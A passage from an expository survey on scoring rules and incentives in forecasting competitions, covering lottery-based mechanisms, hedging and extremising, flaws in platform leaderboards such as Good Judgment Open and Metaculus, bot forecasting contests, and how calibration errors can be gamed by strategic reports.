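Adding more events does not solve this alone. If the organiser averages each contestant's ELF chances over all the events and then draws one winner, even a perfect forecaster in a field of n has at most a 2/n chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, I-ELF, for independent events. The organiser runs a separate lottery for each event, the winner of each lottery gets a point, and the contestant with the most points wins the prize.

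Honesty is strictly best under I-ELF if contestants believe that learning about one event would not change their view of another. A better chance of winning any one point then always means a better chance of winning the prize, so contestants can consider each event separately. The rule also needs a score that never reaches its maximum of 1, to exclude a rare exception. The lottery draws have to wait until all the forecasts are in, because contestants who learned the results along the way could start adjusting their forecasts to their standing.

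As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches 100%. Suppose Dora and Emil forecast a long run of events like the first, each with a true chance of 80%, and both report honestly. If the highest total score wins, Dora has a 95% chance of winning after about 170 events. Under I-ELF, she needs about 27,000 because the lotteries add far more noise than the outcomes do.

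The problem gets worse with more contestants. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster competing against rivals who are wrong about every event. With 100 contestants and 100 events, the perfect forecaster can expect two points and each rival about one, but at least one of the 99 rivals will usually get four by luck.

Their alternative gives up a little honesty to reduce this noise. The organiser adds up each contestant's Brier scores and draws a single winner, with chances in proportion to

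exp(η × total score)

where η is a small positive number that the organiser chooses. If η is very large, the highest scorer almost always wins, and the old incentives return. If it is small, one more unit of score raises the chance of winning by nearly the same proportion whatever else happens, so maximising the chance is almost the same as maximising the expected score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. They call the method regularised, a term from machine learning for making an algorithm less sensitive to small changes in its data.

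The next table applies their formulas to a contest whose organiser wants to be 95% sure that the winner's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Rule | Honesty it ensures | Events that suffice, 100 forecasters | Events that suffice, 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | None (the figures assume honest reports) | 1,500 | 2,400 |
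| I-ELF | Exact, for unrelated events | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Regularised lottery | Within 1 percentage point | 166,000 | 258,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests might need many fewer events. Still, the regularised lottery's main advantage is in very large fields, and it is of little use in a short contest. With η set to 0.0025, as in the table, if a contestant led her rival by 100 points after 100 events, the largest lead possible, she would be only 1.28 times as likely to win as her rival. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to algorithms that weight experts over time.

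### Scoring against other forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, neither ELF nor the regularised lottery has ever decided a meaningful competition. They blame the lotteries' randomness, since organisers want the same entries to produce the same winner every time.

Their own proposal, WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), is deterministic. If an event with a 5% chance happens, an expert who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score through bad luck. WOMAC instead compares her report with the average report, perhaps 4%, of the rivals who did best on the other questions. On data from two tournaments, including the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest with 50 questions and 1,683 complete entries, WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

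That is evidence that WOMAC identifies skill, but historical data cannot show how contestants would behave if WOMAC decided the prize. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how forecasters' errors are distributed, a deterministic contest can have an honest equilibrium if the organiser scores reports against the true probabilities. WOMAC scores them against an average of rivals' reports, which only estimates those probabilities. If the best performers succeeded by exaggerating, the average would be exaggerated too. The proof therefore does not carry over to WOMAC, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

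### Whether many events restore honesty

Honest reporting is not always the best strategy, even in a long contest, because a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to hedge, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Many organisers keep the ordinary rule because they believe that gaming matters only in short contests. The mathematician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

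In the counterexample, one contestant knows the true chance of every event, while the others know nothing and believe 50% each time. Suppose the more likely outcome of each event has a 90% chance, and call it an upset when the other outcome occurs. The informed contestant expects to win easily and can lose only if there is a long run of upsets. Reporting 70% instead of 90% lowers her expected score by 0.04 per event, but it halves the gap between her good and bad scores. Over 32 events, her expected lead falls from 5.1 points to 3.8, while the standard deviation of that lead falls from 1.4 to 0.7. She gives up some of her expected lead to make losing less likely.

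A contestant who reports a probability of q for the more likely outcome beats rivals who all say 50% as long as the share of upsets is below (1.5 − q)/2. The table shows this condition for 32 events, in which she can expect about three upsets.

| Report on the likelier outcome | Most upsets she can have and still win | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | about 1 in 300 |
| 90% (honest) | 9 | about 1 in 1,200 |
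| 70% | 12 | about 1 in 180,000 |
| 51% | 15 | about 1 in 80 million |

Her best report against these rivals is barely above 50%. Like Dora's 91%, it is very close to the rivals' number, but here it understates her confidence.

Monroe and colleagues use the midpoint between the two beliefs, 70% in this case, because it also works when the rivals' reports differ slightly from 50%. A report of 70% beats all the rivals if there are few upsets, and scores better than an honest 90% if there are many. The hedged report therefore wins in every case where a nearly honest one would, and in some others. So no equilibrium is close to honest, however many events there are. They state that with beliefs of 90% and at least 32 events, moving every report by 20 points beats any set of reports that is typically within 4 points of the truth. But the conditions printed with their theorem are stricter. Under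 those conditions, the result would start to apply to beliefs of 90% only at about 2,300 events, and would cover a 4-point margin only at more than a million. The table shows that hedging already helps at 32 events if the rivals report exactly 50%.

The gain is very small, though. Hedging to 70% raises the informed contestant's chance of winning from 99.92% to 99.999%. With 100 events, an honest report would lose less than once in a million contests. Aldous was wrong about a contestant's best report, but one who followed his advice would almost never lose a prize because of it. The bigger problem for an organiser is that the contest gives the informed contestant almost no reason to state what she knows. Over 100 events, she would win more than 99.9% of the time with any report from 51% to 100%.

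Contestants who are behind have the opposite incentive. In equilibrium with one event and one uninformed rival, the informed contestant reports 100%, and the rival reports 0% or 100% with equal probability. This raises the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 30%. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for more than two events, even in this simple setting. Monroe and colleagues suspect that wild guesses stop helping weaker forecasters when there are very many events. Their theorem rules out nearly honest equilibria but does not determine what contestants would do instead.

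### When contestants stay close to their beliefs

Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which two contestants will report almost honestly. Each must be unsure of the other's reports, and the total score difference must have a standard deviation of at least 4, whatever the contestant reports. The contest must also be close, with each contestant's chance of winning roughly between 20% and 80%. Finally, the score difference must not depend too heavily on a few events.

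In such a contest, the score from any one event is small compared with the uncertainty in the total score from the others. A small gain in score therefore adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, whichever way the event turns out. Maximising the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximising the expected score, which a forecaster does under a proper score by reporting honestly. The largest possible misreport shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

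The conditions are hard to meet together. If two forecasters typically differ by 20 points on events with even odds, the standard deviation takes about 400 events to reach 4. With 50 events, as in the Astral Codex Ten contest, it would be about 1.4. But over a long contest, any steady difference in skill adds up until the contest is no longer close.

In larger fields, each contestant has to beat the best of all the others. Even if all are equally skilled, the top rival will probably have had some luck, so honest forecasts are unlikely to score well enough to win. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that in a typical contest, with a pack of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones, the good ones will extremise too. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or far behind, and using a version of the regularised lottery that drops low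 scorers and can therefore use a larger η.

They conjecture that with enough events, the ordinary rule still picks the best forecaster in at least one equilibrium, even if the reports are far from honest. That would suit a company running a contest to hire someone, but it would not help one that wants to use the forecasts.

### The 2017 Kaggle winner

The best-documented field case is that of Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest after modelling his rivals' entries as well as the games. He said he wanted the best chance of a prize, which is the aim theorists assume contestants have.

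The set-up of the contest favoured this approach. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and 2,278 events. The events are all the possible pairings among 68 teams, which contestants had to forecast in advance. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts were for games that were never played. With so few games and so many rivals, luck had a large part in the result. Each contestant could also submit two entries and back one team heavily in the first and its opponent in the second, so that one of the two gambles was sure to succeed.

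Landgraf's account shows that a capable forecaster found it worth the effort to optimise for the prize. It does not show how far his entry departed from his beliefs, whether he would have won without the adjustment, or how many others did the same. Monroe and colleagues cite one more contest in which winners extremised, but winners are a skewed sample, because contestants who gamble and lose rarely give interviews.

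### Whether gamed forecasts are worse in combination

An organiser who only wants a combined forecast might not mind the gaming. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer modelled forecasters who have both private information and some shared public information. Witkowski and colleagues report that in this model, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

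Suppose three forecasters start from a public estimate of 50%, and each has an independent piece of private evidence that moves her to 70%. Their honest reports average 70%, but the combined evidence justifies about 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Averaging honest reports counts the public estimate three times and gives too little weight to the private evidence. If competition pushes all three to report 85%, the average moves closer to 93%.

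Witkowski and colleagues reply that organisers do not have to use a simple average. Statisticians have methods that combine the forecasts, then push the result away from 50%, and in practice these consistently beat simple averaging. In the example, an organiser who knows that the three pieces of evidence are independent can work out 93% from three honest reports of 70%. If the reports were 85% instead, she would also have to know how much each forecaster had exaggerated, which depends on how badly each wanted to win and what each expected the others to say.

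In their reply, Witkowski and colleagues cite no direct comparison, so they don't show which kind of report would do better under the best available method for each. The 2013 result also assumes that everyone knows how the information is distributed, and it concerns only the average. Someone who reads a single contestant's forecast of 85% still cannot tell that the forecaster believes 70%.

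## Rules and records of real forecasting platforms and surveys

On a public forecasting platform, forecasters choose which questions to answer and update their forecasts over the weeks or years that a question stays open. Even if a platform scores each day's forecast with a proper scoring rule, it can still reward something other than honesty, depending on how it combines the scores across days and questions into one number.

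### Questions that can end early

Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, and carries each forecast forward until she changes it. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it averages these daily scores and subtracts the crowd's median score. It then multiplies the difference by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this kind of score is not proper when a question can end early.

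In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. After week two everyone can safely report 0%, so the only choice is what to report before that. If the event happens, the question closes and the average covers just those two weeks. If it doesn't, the same two weeks make up only 2 of the 52. The early report therefore counts 26 times as heavily if the event happens, and the best report r for a belief p satisfies

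r/(1 − r) = 26 × p/(1 − p)

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would then report 74%. The table leaves out the crowd's score, which the forecaster cannot affect. Lower numbers are better.

| Report in the first two weeks | Expected score, averaged over the days the question was open | Expected score, averaged over the scheduled year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.081 | **0.003** |
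| 30% | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 74% | **0.026** | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.029 | 0.028 |

The distortion grows with the length of the question. If the event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the factor is 730 instead of 26, and a forecaster who believes 1% does best by reporting 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, apparently by mistake, since their derivation gives 88%. In a milder example, an event has a 60% chance of happening and can happen only halfway through the question. The best early report is then 75%.

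Many real questions, like these examples, can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They think the crowd's forecast started too high and broadly followed the path that the scoring rule encourages, but they don't think forecasters did this deliberately. This is only one question, and the forecasters may simply have overestimated the chance that he would go.

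Better evidence of motive comes from CSET-Foretell, a platform with the same kind of score. Commenting on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, one of its top forecasters wrote that a positive answer would bring him "a lot of points", while a negative one would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts there. Sempere and Lawsen interpret this as evidence that he had stopped reporting his true probabilities. But his reasoning also partly reflects impatience, which a better way of averaging scores across days would not fix.

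Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its private platform for Superforecasters, its title for its best performers, uses a proper score. The public site's rules, last updated in August 2023, still describe the daily average and the participation rate.

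The remedy is to divide by the question's scheduled length, as in the last column of the table. Metaculus does this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero. The drawback is that a correct forecast earns very little when a question resolves early. If a year-long question resolves after two weeks, a forecaster whose report was earning +68 gets 68 × 2/52, or about +2.6. According to Sempere and Lawsen, such scores surprised so many new users that Metaculus added an explanation to its help pages.

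Leaderboards can reward misstated confidence even if each question's score is proper. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving positively this week and otherwise resolves negatively at the end. An optimist who says 99% on all ten has a perfect record next week, because only the five she got right have resolved. Metaculus therefore assigns each question to the medal period in which it is scheduled to close, so that her five successes and five failures count together.

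### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster can improve her rank by avoiding hard questions. Suppose her average is 0.16 and she knows that an event has a 30% chance. An honest report has an expected score of 0.21, which is worse than 0.16, so she can expect a better average by skipping the question. Sempere and Lawsen show that she should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%. Any report between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever happened. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Lewis describes an even easier method of waiting until the day before a question closes and reporting 100% for an outcome that is by then obvious.

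Subtracting the crowd's score corrects for difficulty, but it gives forecasters a new reason to be selective about which questions they answer. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster who knows the event will not happen reports 0%, she beats the crowd by 0.005 on Good Judgment Open's scale, which is double the one used here. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so even a perfect forecast on this question would lower a good forecaster's average lead. Lewis adds that political questions on the site tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical questions do. Someone who prefers politics may look more skilled for that reason alone.

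The forecaster can do all this while stating her real belief on every question she answers, but her average score then reflects her choice of questions as much as her forecasting skill.

Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip. Good Judgment Open does this in its themed contests, where a skipped question counts as zero. But anyone who usually beats the crowd can then raise her total by answering more questions and answering them sooner, so the total is partly a measure of activity. It may also pay to copy the crowd. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 80%. Their Brier scores average 0.34 whether or not the event happens, while someone who copies their average forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under a score relative to the other forecasters' average score, copying the average forecast never does worse than staying out.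 (The proof does not carry over exactly to Good Judgment Open, which subtracts a median.)

Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot repeating the community's median forecast would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. Ten such bots would probably have won most of the pool. In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the community forecast for a time after each question opened. Its preliminary analysis of two tournaments tested a bot that forecasts 50% while the community forecast is hidden and copies it afterwards. With the forecast hidden for 20 to 30% of each question's duration, that bot would have finished in the bottom half.

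Copying the crowd's forecast is a misreport only if the copier believes something different. Someone who knows nothing about Thai politics and trusts the crowd may believe its number, but someone who drops her own evidence for the safer figure is hedging. The organiser learns nothing new from either. Sempere and Lawsen add that copiers rarely update, which makes the community's forecast slower to respond to news.

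### Leaderboards for single questions

Good Judgment Open also publishes a leaderboard for each question. Lewis writes that the top performers on these leaderboards are typically overconfident forecasters who entered 0% or 100% on the day the question opened and got lucky. This is the simplest case of the rank incentive described in the previous section, because each leaderboard covers only one event.

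Cara, who turned Ben's rain forecasts of 80% and 20% into 100% and 0%, had a worse average Brier score than he did. But she had a perfect score on eight days out of ten, so nobody could have ranked above her on those days. Exaggerating therefore makes a forecaster look better if she advertises her number of first places, but worse if she advertises her average.

Themed contests contain more questions, but often too few to separate skill from luck. Lewis's results on Good Judgment Open ranged from the top 0.1% to well below average. In his best contest, which had a dozen questions, he often said about 20% where the crowd said 40%, and none of the events happened. He says he was lucky, even if his lower numbers were justified. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions in which forecasters aimed for the top five. Skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain report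 to 0% or 100% succeeded most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly succeeded less often than the other three groups, including the unskilled forecasters.

### Metaculus's scores since 2023

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked users mainly by accumulated points. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten users had done worse per question than the community's forecast. In November 2023, Metaculus introduced two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and its leaderboard adds up these scores to reward people who answer many questions. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

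Metaculus designed the Peer leaderboard for people who research a few questions in depth, and tried several ways of ranking them. It first used a plain average of scores, but the leaders had each answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the leaders had answered only 30 to 40. The version it launched had no minimum, but counted anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones.

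That version still discouraged people from joining a question late. Suppose a forecaster with an average of +20 over 40 questions joins another one halfway through. She does as well as usual from then on, but her score for the whole period is +10 because the first half counts as zero. Her average falls to 19.8, although she has forecast no worse than before. The current rule divides the sum of her Peer scores by the sum of her coverage, which is the share of each question's lifetime during which she had a forecast standing. Her average is then 810/40.5, or 20. If a forecaster's total coverage is below 30, Metaculus treats it as 30, so a single lucky score of +90 produces an average of +3. The rule still gives forecasters a reason to avoid questions on which they expect to beat others by less than usual.

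Metaculus changed how it divides tournament prizes in March 2024. Under the old rule, a forecaster's share of the prize grew exponentially with the score, and in some tournaments one person took over 90% of the money. Sylvain announced in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a forecaster's rank would depend on the sum of her Peer scores and her prize on the square of that sum, with nothing for negative totals. When Metaculus applied the new rule to past tournaments, the winner's average share fell from 41% to 21%, while the combined share of the top ten rose from 61% to 73% (Sylvain, *New Tournament Scoring*). Metaculus had also considered prizes proportional to the total itself, which would have been closer to paying for expected score, but rejected them because everyone would have received very little.

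Squaring the total gives forecasters some reason to gamble. Write T for a forecaster's total on all the other questions and s for her score on this one. The average value of the squared total is

T² + 2T × (average of s) + (average of s²)

Honest reporting maximises a forecaster's average score on a question, but the rule squares her total score, which favours scores that vary more. Suppose she and everyone else believe an event is 80% likely. An honest report scores zero whatever happens. If she reports 90%, she gets +12 if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't. With a total of +600 from other questions, this lowers her expected squared total from 360,000 to about 355,700. With a total of +50, it raises it from 2,500 to about 3,050, partly because a negative total counts as zero. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That description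 is fair for strong forecasters in long tournaments, but people with small totals can still gain by exaggerating.

Metaculus can give less weight to closely related questions in a tournament, which limits how much of a forecaster's score depends on one underlying event. Tournaments ending after 1 June 2025 pay no prize below $50, so a forecaster on course for $40 would receive nothing and has little to lose by gambling.

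### Contests for AI forecasters

Software can answer every question as soon as it opens and update daily, so rewards for activity are a poor measure of a bot's judgement. Metaculus's general rules bar bots from winning prizes unless a contest permits it, though people may use AI tools if the forecasts reflect their own decisions. Metaculus also runs separate contests for bots, including a $50,000 tournament in the summer of 2026. These contests are part of FutureEval, a benchmark that Metaculus (2026) uses to compare AI models with professional human forecasters.

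A developer who wants to top the table in a bot contest has the same reason to gamble as a human contestant. On questions about quantities, a bot divides its probability among about 200 narrow ranges. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus limited the most extreme gambles by lowering the most a bot could put on any one range from 59% to 20%. This cuts the best possible plain logarithmic score by about 1.1. A bot with good reason to put 50% on one range can no longer do so, but Metaculus expected the change to affect only a small minority.

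Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which is open to bots as well as people, avoids the problems of timing by ranking entries and dividing its $10,000 prize pool using only the forecasts that stood on 17 January. Later updates don't count, so forecasters gain nothing by checking the news every day, but they also have no reason to keep their forecasts current.

### The Good Judgment Project

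*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of calibration on forecasting platforms, found that forecasts were close to calibrated despite the many ways to gain by stating a false number. It analysed three years of data from the Good Judgment Project, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The project was one of five research teams in IARPA's tournament, and did so much better than the others that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

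Forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and both rose at about the same rate as more information became available. Overall, forecasters were about 3% overconfident, with most of the excess in their most confident forecasts. Moore and colleagues also varied who received training and who worked in online teams. In the training, people learned to consider how often similar events had happened, average different opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. With training and teamwork together, overconfidence fell to 1%.

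An earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, found that political experts were persistently overconfident. Moore and colleagues note that those experts lacked training, practice, prompt feedback and any reward for accuracy. The project's volunteers had all of these to some degree, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Nobody measured the volunteers' beliefs separately from their reports, so the 3% may reflect honest overconfidence or deliberate exaggeration. The volunteers may even have been more overconfident in private and reported cautiously. The training explained how overconfidence and excess caution affect Brier scores, so it could have changed their reports without changing their beliefs.

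The study does make some kinds of distortion unlikely. If everyone with a belief of 70% had stated 80%, the events would have had to happen 77% of the time to leave only three points of overconfidence. Their private beliefs would then have been seven points too cautious, which is possible but would be a coincidence. Exaggeration by some forecasters and hedging by others could cancel out in the average much more easily.

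The result was also obtained under a particular set of rewards. Forecasters qualified for a payment by staying for the year and making at least 25 forecasts, which gave them a much weaker reason to exaggerate than a large prize for first place would. The Brier score that IARPA used for the teams is incentive-compatible for a single forecast, and Moore and colleagues describe it as incentive-compatible without that limit. But the tournament's way of combining scores across days was not proper, according to Good Judgment's reply to Sempere and Lawsen. The project's winning method included pushing its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that some of the benefit may have come from the flawed score, though they guess that the effect was small.

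### Professional economic forecasters

Professional economic forecasters, who predict growth and inflation, compete for clients and attention. They could gain by herding (staying close to the consensus) or by standing out, which makes them look exceptional if they are right. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, devised a way to distinguish either strategy from honest reporting without knowing what any forecaster believes.

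The test depends on the difference between public news, which every forecaster sees, and private information, such as the output of a forecaster's own model. Suppose the two are equally reliable, so an honest forecast of growth gives each a weight of one half. If the public figure rises by one point, the honest forecast rises by half a point, and actual growth also rises by half a point on average. A forecaster who wants to stand out gives the public figure less weight, so her forecast might rise by only 0.2 points, and growth would then exceed it by 0.3 points on average. A herding forecaster gives the public figure too much weight, so growth falls short of her forecast on average. The weights in the table are invented for illustration.

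| Type of forecaster | Rise in forecast after one point of public news | Average error (outcome minus forecast) | Rise in forecast after one point of private news | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Herding | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Standing out | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Honest, but overreacts to all news | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Gemmi and Valchev applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters each quarter predict growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Their main measure of public news was the average forecast from the previous survey, which everyone can see before the next one. They found that forecasters gave too little weight to the previous average and too much to the rest of their information, which is the pattern in the third row.

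Gemmi and Valchev argue that forecasters still have a reason to stand out in this survey, even though it is anonymous, because they also take part in other surveys under their own names and, for convenience, submit the same numbers to both. For comparison, they ran the test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which are published only five years later, and found no sign of under- or overreaction. They also found that the professionals neglected the previous average forecast more than newly published economic data. This fits the theory, because a forecaster who wants to differ from her rivals has a particular reason to move away from what they said last time.

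The evidence that forecasters are acting strategically is still indirect. A forecaster who honestly overrates her own model would also rely on it too much and on public news too little. The comparison with the Federal Reserve doesn't rule this out, since its staff may simply be better at judging their models. An earlier study by Broer and Kohlhas, which Gemmi and Valchev cite, used a similar measure of public news and found both underreaction and overreaction. Gemmi and Valchev say their results differ because they used only the surprising part of the news, which is the part that should change a forecast. Their study is a working paper, and its forecasts are single figures for growth or inflation, not probabilities.

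If Gemmi and Valchev are right, the survey exaggerates how much economists disagree. They estimate that the spread of true beliefs is 20 to 80% smaller than that of the published forecasts. They also estimate that the average published forecast is 30 to 100% more precise than an average of honest beliefs would be. As in the 2013 model of competing forecasters by Lichtendahl and colleagues, each person overstates her private information, but the individual errors largely cancel in the average.

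## Misreporting when calibration error is the score

A forecaster whose pay depends on her calibration error can often reduce it by stating probabilities she doesn't believe, and users then learn less from her forecasts. Paying for calibration sounds sensible because users can take a calibrated forecast's probabilities at face value. Developers already use calibration errors to compare and tune machine-learning models. Moore and colleagues measured the calibration of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, but nobody paid them for it.

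The usual measure is the binned calibration error. The scorer divides the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, for example ten bins of ten points each, and puts every forecast into the bin that contains it. The gap in a bin is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the average report and the share of events that happened. Bins with more forecasts count for more:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × (gap in the bin)

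If every distinct number has its own bin, the result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the earlier rain example, Cara said 100% on five days and 0% on the other five, and was wrong once in each group. Both of her gaps are 20 points, so her error is 0.2. The error is zero for both Ben, who said 80% and 20%, and Ann, who said 50% every day.

### Coarse reports

Suppose an expert knows the true probabilities of 100 unrelated events: 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. If she reports them, each forecast is alone in its bin. For an event with a 30% chance, the gap between forecast and outcome is 70 points if it happens and 30 points if it doesn't, so the expected gap is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. Over all 100 events, her expected calibration error is 0.33, even though she reports the true probabilities. If she instead says 50% every time, all her forecasts share one bin. About half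 of the events happen, give or take four, so her expected error is 0.03.

| Forecasts | Calibration error, one bin per number | Calibration error, ten bins | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.33 | 0.10 | **0.17** |
| 50% every time | **0.03** | **0.03** | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Calibration error compares a probability with a frequency, and the frequency of a single event can only be 0 or 100%. Luck averages out only when many forecasts share a bin, so the expert gains by putting all her forecasts in one. If she reports honestly and there are ten bins, each holds about ten forecasts, and her error is still three times as large as if she always said 50%. Even a forecaster who always says 60%, about ten points too high on average, does as well as the honest expert when there are ten bins, and much better than her when each number has its own bin.

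The example comes from *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which works it out for any number of events. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves more generally that, under the standard calibration measures, a forecaster who replaces all her reports with their average never increases her error, whatever the outcomes.

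### Compensating reports

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also use later forecasts to offset calibration error caused by earlier bad luck. Suppose she predicts 100 tosses of a fair coin and then 100 events whose outcomes she already knows. She correctly says 50% for each toss, and 56 come up heads. Her 50% forecasts now have a six-point gap between forecast and frequency. They will be half of her 200 forecasts, so if she stays honest, her final calibration error will be 0.03.

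She can eliminate her calibration error by choosing 12 events that she knows will not happen and saying 50% for each. The 50% bin then contains 112 forecasts, and exactly half of the events, 56, happened. She correctly reports 0% or 100% for the remaining events, so they add no calibration error. But anyone who relied on her forecasts would have prepared for 12 events that she knew would not happen, and her average Brier loss rises from 0.125 to 0.14.

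Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, use a shorter cycle of one coin toss, one event that is certain not to happen and one that is certain to happen. The forecaster says 50% for the event that won't happen if the toss lands heads, and for the one that will if it lands tails. This cancels the error from the toss, so her calibration error is zero at the end of every cycle.

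Misreporting can also lower calibration error when outcomes are uncertain. Haghtalab and colleagues consider independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 100%. Their measure is smooth calibration error, which treats nearby reports such as 50% and 50.1% almost as if they shared a bin. They prove that an honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of events. A strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of that number, which grows much more slowly.

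### Calibration without knowledge

The statistician A. P. Dawid proposed calibration as a criterion for probability forecasts in 1982. He showed that a forecaster who reports her real probabilities and updates them consistently must expect to be calibrated in the long run. It is therefore reasonable to require calibration of an honest expert, but being calibrated doesn't show that a forecaster is honest or an expert.

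A forecaster who follows a fixed rule and knows nothing about the weather cannot be sure of becoming calibrated. If it stays dry whenever she gives a 50% or higher chance of rain, and rains whenever she gives a lower one, the gap between her forecasts and the observed frequency of rain is at least 50 percentage points in every bin. This requires the weather to depend on her exact forecast, which it can't do if she chooses her number partly at random.

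Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated whatever the weather does. In one simple method, the forecaster uses only the numbers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each number she tracks a surplus, which is the count of rainy days on which she used it minus the count it implies. The surplus cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. So there must be two neighbouring numbers where the lower has been too low or exactly right and the higher has been too high or exactly right.

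Suppose the surplus is +3 at 50% and −1 at 60%. She says 50% with probability 1/4 and 60% with probability 3/4. If it rains, either the surplus at 50% moves further from zero or the surplus at 60% moves closer to it, depending on which number she drew. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected effects on the sum of the squared surpluses almost cancel whether or not it rains, so the surpluses grow much more slowly than the number of days. She can therefore make her calibration error as small as she likes, without any evidence about the next day's weather, if she spaces her numbers closely enough and continues for long enough.

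Many other tests have the same weakness. Suppose a test of fixed length uses only the forecasts and outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can pass it at least 95% of the time by reporting them, whatever they are. If we treat the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather has a single randomised method that passes with a probability as close to 95% as she likes against every possible sequence of weather.

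Requiring a low Brier loss is a different kind of test, because even a perfect forecaster can fail it. If rain is a coin toss every day, nobody can expect a loss below 0.25. But if the weather has a pattern, someone who has noticed it can do better than someone who hasn't. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart give an example in which rain very often lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who says 90% on the second day and 10% on the third has an expected loss of 0.09 on those days, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. A randomising forecaster with no knowledge can match the first forecaster's calibration, but isn't guaranteed to match her Brier loss.

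### Calibeating

The Brier loss is the sum of a squared version of the calibration error and a term called refinement, which is how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Refinement is low if the forecaster gives wet days different forecasts from dry days, whatever numbers she uses.

| Forecasts | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
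| Ben, 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cara, 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Coin tosses and known events, honest | 0.002 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| The same, with 12 compensating reports | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

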